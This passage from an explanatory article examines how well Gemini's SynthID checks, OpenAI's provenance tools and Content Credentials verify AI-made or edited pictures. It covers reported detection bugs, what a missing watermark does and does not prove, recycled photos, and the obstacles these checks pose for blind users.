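- The picture was "an authentic photograph". Gemini didn't mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name, and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic.
- According to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the picture, though another company's might have.

The Intercept had already published a story based on the first answer. Google couldn't reproduce that answer and didn't explain the discrepancy. Either Gemini's first report of a watermark was wrong or it later missed a real one, and outsiders had no independent SynthID detector to check which. The second answer is the most troubling because it gave false reassurance about an edit that the White House didn't dispute, and the detector may not have run.

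Schenk found a more regular error in July. He gave Gemini an AI-made picture of a robot and a real photograph of himself, plus a short video of each. In each of four chats, he uploaded one item and asked about SynthID, then did the same with its counterpart. Gemini repeated the first result for the second file every time. It therefore reported a watermark in a real file checked after a fake, and no watermark in a fake checked after a real file.

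The mistake seems to have happened between the detector and the reply, since a graphic showed Gemini contacting the detection tool after each question. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this.

The bug is also a reason to be cautious about small tests in which every file is fake. If NewsGuard had uploaded its five Google-made pictures in one chat while the bug existed, one successful detection could have produced all five correct answers. Nothing indicates that this happened, but including a real photograph in the test would have ruled it out.

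A standalone detector avoids the errors a chatbot can introduce when it rewrites a detection result. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, gave an example on the day Google opened its public detection website. He had a picture, made entirely with Google's AI, of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. Gemini answered that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men.

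### What "no signal found" means

OpenAI's help page lists several reasons why its tools might find no watermark or metadata in an AI-generated picture. The picture may predate these signals, have lost them, or come from an unsupported product or another company's generator. OpenAI Academy's *Spot The Fake* (2026), a lesson for journalists, likewise teaches that a missing signal doesn't prove an image is real.

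Google's help page says that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, "it means the image or video wasn’t created or edited by Google AI". The page later says that the watermark may be undetectable after many alterations. A missing watermark therefore doesn't rule out Google AI for a picture that people have copied and compressed many times.

A missing signal is stronger evidence that a picture is real when w, the share of fakes with a signal the tool can read, is larger. The formula for wrong "real" verdicts gives the chance that a picture without a signal is fake, with w replacing the share of fakes caught. The false-alarm rate is zero if the tool never finds a signal in a real photograph.

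Suppose half of the pictures are fake, 40% of the fakes come from generators that the tool covers, and the watermark survives in 80% of those (all invented values). Then w is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A picture with no signal would have about a 40% chance of being fake, compared with 50% before the check. If the tool never made false detections, a detected signal would prove that one of the covered tools had processed the picture.

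Google says it has watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos, up from 100 billion in May 2026. These totals don't measure how well watermark checks catch fakes, which depends on which generators people use to make them and how many still carry a readable watermark when somebody checks.

### Edited and recycled pictures

Even a correctly detected watermark doesn't show how much of an edited picture AI changed, which is the main question for such a picture. OpenAI warns that a signal doesn't show whether its tools generated or edited the content, or to what extent, and Google's positive result refers to "all or part" of the picture. The watermark therefore can't resolve Novak's question about Grimace.

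The light and heavy edits in NewsGuard's test of commercial detectors could carry the same watermark if the same tool made them, even though only the heavy edits changed the pictures' meaning.

Google says small edits may not carry a detectable watermark, so Gemini may return an unclear result. But a small edit can reverse a picture's meaning, as when somebody erased two parked vehicles to make it look as if a fire hazard was gone. Edits made by hand in an ordinary photo editor carry no AI watermark.

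Content Credentials are more useful for edited pictures because they can list each change and the tool that made it, and the Gemini app can summarise this history. But this only works if every editing program updates the record and the record is still attached when the picture reaches the user. Gemini also supports only version 2.2 and later of the standard and can't read credentials stored separately from the file, so an honestly labelled picture can produce an error.

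A correct result can mislead when the picture is recycled. Someone who uploads the 2019 flood photograph may learn that no AI watermark was found and conclude that the flood happened this morning. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that its tool doesn't confirm whether content appears in the correct context.

Few old photographs will have the camera credentials that could expose a false date. According to Richardson and Kohli, Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, was the first smartphone whose built-in camera app attached Content Credentials to photographs. They expected Instagram to start labelling pictures that carry these credentials, which would help with new photographs.

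### Provenance checks for blind users

It is unclear whether Be My AI, Seeing AI or any screen reader reports Content Credentials or SynthID watermarks to users. Be My Eyes' help pages don't mention such a check, but the app may still have one.

Neither Google's help page nor OpenAI's Verify page covers screen readers, so it is also unclear how well the checking tools work with them. Gemini gives its answer as text, which a screen reader should be able to speak. Google advises people checking a screenshot to crop tightly around the picture and avoid collages, which looks difficult for someone who can't see where the picture ends. The graphic showing Gemini contacting its detector appears only briefly, and a blind user who missed it would have no easy way to know whether the check had run.

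Gemini's limit of about ten image checks in 24 hours is another obstacle. It may be enough for checking an occasional suspicious picture, but not for someone who can't pick out suspicious pictures by eye and so wants every picture in a news feed checked.

OpenAI's provenance API would be more convenient, because Be My Eyes could run the check itself and add any positive result to the description. It would need to check only pictures that users share from other apps, not photos they take of things like pill bottles. The checks are free, but the API has strict rate limits. OpenAI grants higher limits mainly for public-interest provenance work such as fact-checking and newsroom verification, so it is unclear whether an assistive app would qualify.

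If the check is positive, "OpenAI's tools made or edited this image" is a fair summary, but "this image is fake" claims too much. If the check finds nothing, it is probably better not to mention it than to say "no AI detected", which many listeners would take to mean the image is real.

Google instructs users to begin the Gemini check by asking about the picture's origin, so a request for only a description may not trigger the check. Testers could find out by asking Gemini to describe pictures with a confirmed SynthID watermark.
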